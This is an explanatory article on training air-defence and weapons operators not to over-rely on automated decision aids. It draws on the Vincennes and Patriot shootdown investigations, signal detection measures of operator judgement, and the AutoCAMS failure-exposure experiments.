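# Training Weapons Operators Not to Over-Trust Automation

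## What over-trust in automation is and how a change in it is measured

Over-trust in automation means relying on an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. It occurs wherever people supervise machines that usually work, such as in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factory control rooms. The stakes are higher with weapons. The crew of a missile battery, the pilot of a drone and the officer who reads an AI system's list of possible targets all have to catch the machine's mistakes before anyone fires, but people who work with reliable machines tend to stop looking for mistakes. Armed forces try to reduce this tendency through training. Judging whether the training works requires a precise definition of the tendency and a standard for what counts as reducing it.

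### The operator's job

When an air-defence crew's radar detects an approaching aircraft, the crew's screens show it as a track, an object the sensor system is following, along with the identity and type the system has assigned to it. If the track is labelled "hostile", the crew can accept the label and fire, or reject it and hold fire while it looks further. The crew may have only a few minutes to choose.

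The mode determines how much of the work the crew does itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, and find that both have much the same series of modes. In the least automated mode, a person identifies each track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio question that an aircraft's transponder answers. In the second mode, the computer identifies tracks from similar data. In the third, it also picks out the threatening tracks, and a person orders the engagement. In the most automated mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person halts it.

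At higher levels of automation, a computer runs the process while a person monitors it, sets goals and intervenes when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. As long as the crew must still accept or reject the computer's label, the computer is a decision aid, a system that offers a person a classification, diagnosis or recommendation. In the highest mode, the crew can only veto, so doing nothing amounts to agreeing.

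### Over-trust and its neighbours

Trust differs from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and lack the time to switch it on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Lee and See use "overtrust" for an attitude, trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. For weapons, the behavioural sense is more useful, because a crew that privately doubts a label and fires anyway does the same harm as a crew that believed it.

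Complacency is a narrower term that means checking or monitoring automation less than the task requires. Researchers measure it by what the operator looks at. In the air-defence example, a complacent operator never opens the window that shows the aircraft's altitude and IFF reply. If the label is right, no harm follows, and only a record of eye movements or keystrokes would reveal the lapse.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. An operator with this bias may open every window, see that the aircraft is climbing like an airliner, and still give more weight to the word "hostile". Eye-tracking would not detect this bias, because the operator did look at the information. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, since someone who has stopped searching for information has usually stopped looking at it too. The review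 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of related phenomena, with attention central to both.

Both tendencies lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a Patriot crew in 2003 confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the automation gave no alert, as when an aid leaves an attacker unmarked and so nobody looks at it. In a case Lee and See cite, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

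Over-trust means relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies, and detecting it takes many decisions. A single error of either kind does not prove it. If an aid is nearly always right and nothing on the screen contradicts it, the operator was reasonable to follow it, even if the label turns out to be wrong.

The opposite mismatch, under-trust, is rejecting or ignoring automation that is right. Researchers also call it algorithm aversion when the source is an algorithm. In Lee and See's example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the mills' potential gains from them.

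Calibrated trust, which lies between the two, is reliance that rises and falls with the automation's actual reliability in each kind of situation. Suppose an aid hardly ever mistakes a ballistic missile for something else but often misjudges slow aircraft near an airport. A calibrated operator accepts the aid's missile labels at once and checks its labels for slow aircraft. An operator with the same moderate trust in everything trusts the missile labels too little and the aircraft labels too much. That operator lacks what Lee and See call "resolution", the precision with which a person's trust separates different levels of capability.

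### Why reliable automation breeds over-trust

Checking automation takes attention, and a crew has little to spare. According to the 2010 review, complacency appears when people handle several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An operator who also has to answer the radio, follow friendly flights and report to a headquarters saves time by skipping a check that almost never finds a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues describe similar behavior among users of language models, who may accept output without verifying it when a task demands more thought than they have time for.

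Repetition then strengthens the habit. An operator who checks every label finds, on average, one mistake in 20 checks if the aid is right 95% of the time, but only one in 1,000 if it is right 99.9% of the time. Skipping a check saves a few seconds immediately and nearly always does no harm. An operator who skips the check on a wrong label may never learn that it was wrong, unless someone reviews the engagement afterwards. The operator's own experience then makes the aid seem more reliable than it is.

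This is close to a sensible way of using limited attention, which is part of why it is hard to train out. The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. A good overall record averages over all the situations in which people have used the aid, most of them ordinary, so it is little guide to unusual ones, such as an airliner flying into a gun battle. Operators cannot easily work out the exceptions themselves, because, as Lee and See point out, people rely on trust where automation is too complex for them to understand completely.

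Four kinds of training are meant to reduce over-trust. In failure exposure, instructors make the automation fail so that trainees experience the failure firsthand. Teaching how the automation works shows operators what causes its mistakes, so that they can predict where it will make them. In a verify-before-engage drill, the crew practises a sequence that requires a defined check of the target before they release weapons. Practising without the automation maintains the operator's own skill at the task, which they need to check the machine's output.

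The 2010 review concludes that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These conclusions carry weight because they rest on a survey of the experiments up to that date, and they rule out experience alone as a cure. But a commander would still want a course that halved the number of commission errors, even though it would not prevent automation bias.

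### Better judgement or more suspicion

If a crew rejects many more of the aid's wrong recommendations after a course, it may have become better at judging when the aid is wrong, or only more suspicious of whatever the aid recommends. A crew that rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake but would never defend anything. Evaluating any claim about training therefore requires distinguishing between better judgement and greater suspicion.

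*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) proposes using signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, to study people who oversee AI. The theory separates a person's sensitivity to errors from their response bias, which is a general readiness or reluctance to call something an error.

The idea runs as follows. Each recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how wrong it looks, built from the altitude, the speed, the IFF reply and whatever else is on the screen. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but the two groups overlap: some right ones look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. The operator has a response threshold, and rejects every recommendation that looks worse than that. Lowering the threshold means rejecting more recommendations of both kinds. To reject more of the wrong ones without also giving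 up more of the right ones, the operator needs the two groups to stand further apart. The distance between them is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of right recommendations rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A crew that cannot tell good advice from bad rejects both at the same rate, so its d′ is zero however suspicious it is. The crew's threshold for rejecting advice, c, is half the sum of the same two z values, with the sign reversed. It is high for a crew that seldom rejects advice and negative for one that rejects it readily.

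In an invented example, an aid makes 1,000 recommendations to treat a track as hostile, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. An untrained crew rejects 10 of the wrong ones (a share of 0.20) and 19 of the right ones (0.02), so d′ is −0.84 − (−2.05), or about 1.2. Two other crews, A and B, start at the same level and take different training courses.

| Crew | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | Right recommendations rejected (of 950) | d′ | Threshold c | Mistakes of both kinds |
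|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 19 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 59 |
| A, after training | 40 | 38 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 48 |
| B, after training | 40 | 338 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 348 |

An evaluator who counted only commission errors would rate both courses equally, because each crew now stops 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations. Crew A improved mostly by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from good ones. Crew B's d′ has not changed, and the crew rejects more than a third of the good recommendations, which in this example means rejecting 338 that correctly identified real attackers.

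Crew A's threshold also fell, so some of its gain comes from suspicion. By the formula, if the untrained crew had kept its d′ of 1.2 and only become suspicious enough to reject 38 right recommendations, it would have caught about 15 of the wrong ones. Better judgement accounts for the other 25 or so that Crew A caught.

Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because a crew that never checks a usually correct aid still gets a high score. A crew that accepted all 1,000 recommendations without checking them would make 50 mistakes, fewer than the untrained crew and only two more than crew A.

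A lower threshold can still be useful. Compared with the untrained crew, crew B stops 30 more wrong engagements but also rejects good advice 319 more times. That trade is worthwhile if firing on a wrong label does more than about eleven times the harm of holding fire on a right one. A commander might well think it does near a busy airliner route, but probably not under missile attack. But a commander can get such a shift by issuing an order, so a training programme that claims to have taught people something should be able to show a higher d′.

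d′ can't be calculated from a study that reports only how many failures people caught, because it also depends on how they respond to right recommendations. The experiment also needs a fair number of failures. If each trainee meets only five, one who catches four has a d′ about 0.6 higher than one who catches three, and d′ has no finite value for one who catches all five unless the researchers apply a correction. Including enough failures conflicts with realism, because realistic automation fails rarely, and that rarity produces over-trust.

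When errors are rare, even a well-trained operator will also find that most of the recommendations they reject were right. If crew A's aid erred once in 1,000 recommendations and the crew rejected the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as before, it would reject about 50 right recommendations for every wrong one it stopped.

### An experiment on suspicion

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the simplest intervention, which is telling people to be sceptical. They recruited 61 students for a laboratory experiment and 70 people for an online version. Some participants sorted abstract figures by rules they had not been told, and others sorted pictures of faces and everyday objects into real and fake. Everyone first did the task alone, then did it again in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the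 advice themselves so that they knew which of it was wrong. Partway through the second session, the advice became much worse for a while. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had read an instruction to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice; the others had read neutral information.

The sceptical group did worse, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to do better. Participants also repeatedly rated how much they trusted and distrusted the advice, on a seven-point scale. After the bad phase, reported trust rose and distrust fell, with no difference between the two groups. The researchers had expected trust to fall.

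The result shows that urging people to doubt a machine can lower their performance. It cannot show that training fails, because the participants were sorting pictures for a small payment and the chance of a bonus, with no lives at stake, and one written instruction is much weaker than a course. The result also gives a reason to be wary of any study whose only evidence is a questionnaire about trust, since the questionnaire scores here rose just after the advice had gone bad.

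The first session is worth copying because it showed Peters and Scharlau what each participant decided alone. They could then separate people who already agreed with the advice from people who switched their answer to match it. Without that baseline, a crew that accepts a correct label out of deference to the aid looks the same as one that accepts it after working out the identity for itself.

### USS Vincennes: the cost of ignoring a system that was right

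Under-trust also causes deaths. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the shootdown killed 290 people.

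The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between detection and impact. The tapes show that the airliner was climbing the whole time. Around the time of the missile launch, the system recorded it at about 12,000 feet, ascending, at 380 knots, but the sailor in charge of identification recalled 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. Operators had reported a descent over the ship's internal net, and the officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking his own console, which showed the altitude increasing. He testified that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them". The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

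Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against automation and link it to Navy training and doctrine that favoured human decisions. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which the official record contradicts. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied altitude, speed and transponder codes, from which the crew had to infer the type. Some of the crew misread the system's altitude figure and others did not look at it. There is no sign that they weighed the figure and decided to overrule it. This is under-trust in the sense of ignoring automation that is right, which is different from disliking machines. Navy medical officers who advised the investigation spoke of "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once people were convinced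 an F-14 was attacking, they distorted the data to fit.

That conviction came partly from a separate IFF display, which had briefly shown a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Its operator had left the query aimed at the area of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main system never attached that code to the track. Within a few minutes, the crew accepted a wrong cue from one device and ignored correct data from another. Training the crew to distrust equipment in general might have helped prevent the first mistake, but it would have made the second more likely.

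How much the altitude mattered is disputed. Crowe doubted that this one item would have determined the captain's decision, given that the aircraft was closing on the ship, had answered no warnings, and left the captain under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, although he was judging the danger to a different ship.

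The investigation recommended changing live missile exercises so that some target drones fly the profiles of airliners and use airliners' transponder codes, close to other drones that simulate an attack. This would let instructors count both the simulated airliners a crew fires on and the simulated attackers it lets through.

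## Patriot crews: how training fed over-trust and what was changed

Fifteen years after the Vincennes, US Army missile crews made the opposite mistake by trusting their system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. This became the best-documented military case of over-trust because the Army asked its own psychologists how its crews had come to rely on the system so heavily, and they worked on the problem for years.

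### The Tornado shootdown

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The Patriot crew's screen showed the supposed missile heading straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query brought no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen instantly.

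The computer mislabeled the Tornado because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The lack of an IFF reply had other causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know that it was not answering IFF queries. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked full information about the air traffic around them.

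According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have relabelled it as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The difference matters for training because a minute might be enough to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly traffic, while ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen. The board's figure seems more reliable, since the board had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions his only in passing.

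It is not obvious that the crew over-trusted the computer that night, because the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the missile label. But the computer had already counted the missing reply, which was caused by a broken transponder, as one of its reasons for that label, so the crew had no independent confirmation from it.

The crew's earlier training is stronger evidence of over-trust. The board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It described this crew as fully trained, but on generic threats, and their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

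### How crews came to trust the labels

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led what became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. His team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people around the fort and watched crews train. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where incidents like the two firings were almost inevitable, rather than have the firing decisions analysed again.

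Crews over-trusted Patriot partly because their job had changed without anyone redesigning it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more cluttered and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, engaging Iraq's Scud missiles was too fast and complex for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the result, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Operators had become supervisors of a computer, but nobody had worked out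 what was left for them to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it.

A series of operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and Hawley found that information about it never reached operator training, tactics or written procedures. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they could not calibrate their trust in it. The branch's culture also encouraged "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes.

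The style of training made this worse. Instructors taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a routine to master. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Units then tested crews on the same routines, so a crew that passed had good reason to think it was ready for combat. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the two places that controlled engagements, the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's coordination centre. These operators had little experience to judge the computer's label by, and their training gave them no reason to doubt it.

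On this account, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that training had helped produce their over-trust.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Records show whether testers knew about the misclassifications and whether instructors taught crews about them. The RAF board also found fault with the doctrine and training, but it was not entirely independent because it shared information with the American investigators. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he did not invent his explanation after the fact. However, he had a long-held view to defend, and he is the main source for most of what happened later.

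It is harder to establish how much the training contributed. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors and counted firing doctrine and crew training together as one. It concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the wrong label and the engagement, whatever the crew had learned. The investigators also started from the failures, but crews from the same branch, with the same habits of reacting quickly and trusting the system, correctly engaged nine ballistic missiles. More suspicious crews might have spared both aircraft but let a missile through.

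Neither Hawley nor the RAF board reports how many right and wrong labels crews rejected during the war, so d′ cannot be calculated. Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is 18%, the rate that alarmed Vane, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

### Training time and "unbriefed surprises"

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long it took to prepare people for three similar jobs. The American Patriot figures are based on estimates from experts in the branch.

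| Job | Time to qualify | How trainees spend it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot schooling, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot fire-control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

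The courses differed in content as well as length. More than half of the American enlisted course was about maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for learning to fight the air battle, while Israeli operator training was entirely about the air battle. Israeli operators also had to keep passing practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The air traffic academy had roughly two instructors for every student.

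Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either longer programme was the right length. They cited research suggesting that reaching an entry level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. But they did not compare how often American and Israeli crews accepted wrong labels. Israel also chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants, so its officers might have performed better than American officers even with the same training. Since the 2010 review found complacency in experts too, more months of ordinary practice might not be enough to prevent it.

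A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot's performance. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted by Hawley and colleagues). In these scenarios, crews used to rehearsing a known routine would have to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

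Hawley and colleagues supported the idea but thought it could easily go wrong. If instructors only added the 2003 incidents to their exercises, crews would learn to recognise those incidents, but the next war would bring different ones. An abnormal event that appears in every exercise becomes routine. Hawley and colleagues estimated that trainees start to recognise a scenario and tailor their actions to it after about three uses. Instructors would therefore need a steady supply of new scenarios, and a review after each one explaining why decisions were right or wrong. Crews were meant to avoid both "blind faith and wholesale mistrust", but Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could do so.

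### What the Army changed and what it kept up

The quickest changes had little to do with training. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers in standby so that the computer could not fire immediately, but this did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. The Air Force, which had operational control of the units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track.

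These measures make it impossible to judge the training by what happened afterwards, because a fall in friendly-fire incidents could come from better crews, better software, Weapon Safe or the loss of permission to shoot.

In 2006, the Army ran an operational test of a major software upgrade and a new battalion command post, which was meant to give the people making firing decisions a fuller picture of the air battle. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare for months. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach their performance targets. During the test, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent". The results show that the new software and command post did not make up for poor preparation. They do not show that the recommended training failed, because the test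 unit had mostly received the old kind. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's training standard did.

The team then built a small version of the training it wanted, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It used stand-alone training equipment, new instructional modules and expert operators as instructors. Trainees learned by deliberate practice, working repeatedly on particular skills while an expert watched and corrected them. The team tried the training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit to see how well it worked and how the branch would receive it. Hawley reports positive results on both counts but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

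Units became able to acquire stand-alone trainers, but there was little follow-up on the plan to reorganise training around deliberate practice, which the team considered most important. Normal personnel moves also kept breaking up crews before they became proficient.

Hawley's 2007 report helps explain why training problems lingered. When an operational test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan to fix it before the Army would release the equipment. The Army's evaluators could report training faults to the commands responsible but had no authority to demand a plan. According to Hawley, over the previous two decades people in the programme had often dismissed signs of trouble with operators as training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

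Some things had improved by 2017, most importantly, in Hawley's view, the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. Exercises included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees to query the system to check its labels. But training was not substantially longer, and operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. Hawley and colleagues had feared this pattern in 2006, but Hawley gives no counts that would show whether the incidents had become rarer.

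### What Patriot soldiers thought of the problem

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. They drew eight problems from earlier studies of supervisory control, wrote them on cards, and asked each soldier to sort the cards by how much damage each problem could do to a mission. The results below cover 26 soldiers and exclude three who specialised in communications or launchers. A score of 8 means the most damaging.

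| Problem | Average score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 | 6 |
| Tunnel vision | 4.8 | 5 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 | 4 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 |
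| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 | 2 |

Most soldiers ranked automation bias low. It came seventh, and the score they gave it most often was 1. They said the Army had stressed the severe consequences of automation bias in firing decisions so heavily throughout training that they would not simply go along with the system. Taken at face value, this is a success, because in 2003 the culture was to trust Patriot without question, and about 15 years later soldiers could explain why that was dangerous.

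The soldiers may have learned to talk about the bias without becoming less prone to it. Warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, worried about it more than the others did, and Drzymala and colleagues had the impression that soldiers who knew the system better were more aware of the danger. Highly experienced soldiers said operators could still rely on the system too much for things other than firing decisions, and some connected the risk to long watches. The groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparisons, so the difference between warrant officers and the rest may be due to chance.

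The sorting task partly explains the low score for automation bias. Each soldier had to rank the eight problems, so a low rank means only that the other problems seemed worse. The problems also overlap, since soldiers said automation bias can result from not understanding the system, their top-ranked problem. A soldier could therefore take the bias seriously and still rank its cause far above it.

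This evidence is not enough to show that training had solved the problem. People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and urging people to be sceptical did not help in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. Hawley's remark about off-script tests, made two years before the interviews came out, is also evidence against it.

### The Navy's approach

Despite the similar modes, the Navy uses Aegis differently from how the Army uses Patriot. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a Patriot battery, two people in the control station work directly with the system. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly and advised having as many aircraft as possible examine an unidentified contact. Patriot crews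 had received no comparable warning about wrong labels.

This guidance probably would not have saved the Tornado. Under the same manual, sailors had to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. The Patriot crew had a minute at most and no reply. Staffing like the Navy's, along with working communications, might have helped, because more people would have had more information about who was flying where.

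The Navy had also reconsidered its training after the Vincennes. After more than ten years of research, it concluded that Aegis operators needed practice making decisions that routine drills did not cover, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley and colleagues thought the Army should adopt both conclusions.

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet came from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, in the cruiser's own strike group. The U.S. Navy attributed the incident partly to too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, and to a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members correcting one another. Janes reported that investigators also blamed poor cohesion across the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser narrowly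 missed a second jet, and describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had.

These findings show that a service can put people at the centre of its firing decisions and still give them too little practice together. They do not establish that the Gettysburg's crew over-trusted Aegis, and a handful of incidents cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer.

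## Letting trainees experience automation failures

Shootdowns can show that a crew was poorly trained, but they are weak evidence about what better training would achieve, because too much else changes between incidents. Experiments can hold those other factors constant. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on exposing trainees to automation failures, using a much simpler form of the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot crews.

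Instructors can warn trainees that the automation can fail, or they can have trainees experience failures themselves. A warning takes almost no effort, while someone has to build failures into a simulator, so exposure is worth the trouble only if it works better than a warning. The Berlin researchers therefore warned everyone and made the automation fail for only some. Any difference between the groups should come from that experience or from chance. Because every group was warned, the experiments could not measure the effect of the warning by itself.

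Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that would explain why experiencing failures teaches operators more than hearing about them. In the first, each correct recommendation leads the operator to check a little less. In the second, a failure leads the operator to check more, and this effect is stronger. Someone who has only heard about failures has experienced only successes, so only the first loop has been operating.

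### The simulated spacecraft

All the Berlin experiments used versions of AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. A decision aid called AFIRA then sounds an alarm, gives a diagnosis and proposes a repair. The participant can order the repair immediately or check the diagnosis first.

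Participants check a diagnosis by looking at the cabin's own data, such as tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each item stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the click log records what each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had identified in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis (two to four for most faults), so they could score each check as the percentage of those readings the participant viewed.

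At the same time, participants had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared. These tasks competed with AFIRA for their attention, which is the condition in which complacency develops.

A repair took 60 seconds and did nothing if the diagnosis was wrong, so people who accepted a false diagnosis could find out about a minute later, but weapons crews often get no such feedback.

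AFIRA's alarm draws attention to a problem, much as Patriot picks out a threatening track, and its diagnosis identifies the problem, much as Patriot labels the track. Operators may make an omission error if the alarm stays silent, or a commission error if the diagnosis is false. The main experiments were otherwise unlike combat, since the participants were engineering students with some hours of training, they were not under fire, and their mistakes harmed only a simulated cabin.

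### Lessons that stay with the part that failed

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the first experiment of the series, which had 24 participants. One group experienced false diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did, but looked at the cabin's data no more often while no alarm was showing. They had become warier of its diagnoses but still assumed that no alarm meant no fault.

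When the aid later gave a false diagnosis in the test, five participants (21%) followed it. That is too few errors to compare the two groups usefully. The experiment is evidence that exposure to failures changes how people check the aid, but it does not show whether it prevents mistakes.

Bahner and colleagues then made the alarm fail instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On the second day, they trained with AFIRA on ten faults, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for one group and missed two for the other, though every diagnosis it gave was right.

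The researchers took care that nobody in the exposed group overlooked the misses. Participants had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

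| In the test | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The exposed group watched the cabin more closely during quiet periods, opening about a third more readings, and caught most of the faults that the alarm missed. The gap at the first miss is very large, but the groups were tiny, and the percentages correspond to about eight of 10 people against two of 11. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the true effect could be much smaller than 62 percentage points.

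By the second miss, the gap had nearly closed because the warned group had improved. That group had probably just learned from a real failure what the exposed group had learned in training, and learned it about as well. The second fault seems unlikely to have been easier to spot, since the exposed group did no better on it than on the first.

People learn from an automation failure whenever it happens, so the benefit of exposing trainees to failures is only that the first one happens in a classroom instead of in service. In many jobs, that difference would hardly justify the cost of a simulator. It might for a missile battery, where the first failure in service can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard.

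The result was very different for the false diagnosis at the end of the test. Of the 23 participants, 17 accepted it, even though the exposed group had by then seen the alarm fail four times and the other group twice. The errors were split almost equally between the two groups. Both groups had also checked diagnoses to the same extent throughout, opening about 60% of the relevant readings on average.

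The people who caught the false diagnosis had already been checking more than those who followed it. Over the first nine faults, when AFIRA was always right, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, while the others opened 49%. This is a correlation, and the careful checkers may also have understood the system better. Still, how closely a person watched for silent faults did not predict whether they would follow the false diagnosis.

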